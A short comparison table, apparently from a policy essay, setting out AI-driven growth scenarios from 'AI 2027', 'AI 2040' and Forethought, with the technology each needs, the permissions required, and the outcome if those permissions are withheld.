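| *AI 2027*: building across inhabited land in 2030 | Much better robots and factories | Permission to use the land | Growth stays within the zones, the oceans and other permitted areas |
| *AI 2040*: robot production growing up to fourfold a year | Enough factories, parts and power to reach the limit | Fast approvals in the zones | Production may fall below the limit, and permits become cheap |
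| *AI 2040*: growth held below what factories could achieve | Factories able to exceed the limit | An enforced international limit | Production grows faster until a physical shortage stops it |
| Forethought: tenfold output from AI-directed workers | Training, better organisation, more materials and equipment | Some changes to labour and licensing rules | About sixfold if the number of manual workers can't grow |
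| Forethought: robots doubling in about a year | Capable robots and quickly built factories | Approvals that don't leave finished plants idle | Growth slows, especially if delays come after construction |
| Forethought: tiny machines doubling in days or weeks | Technology that doesn't yet exist | Permission to build and release them | Use may be delayed or banned, but a waiver can't supply the technology |
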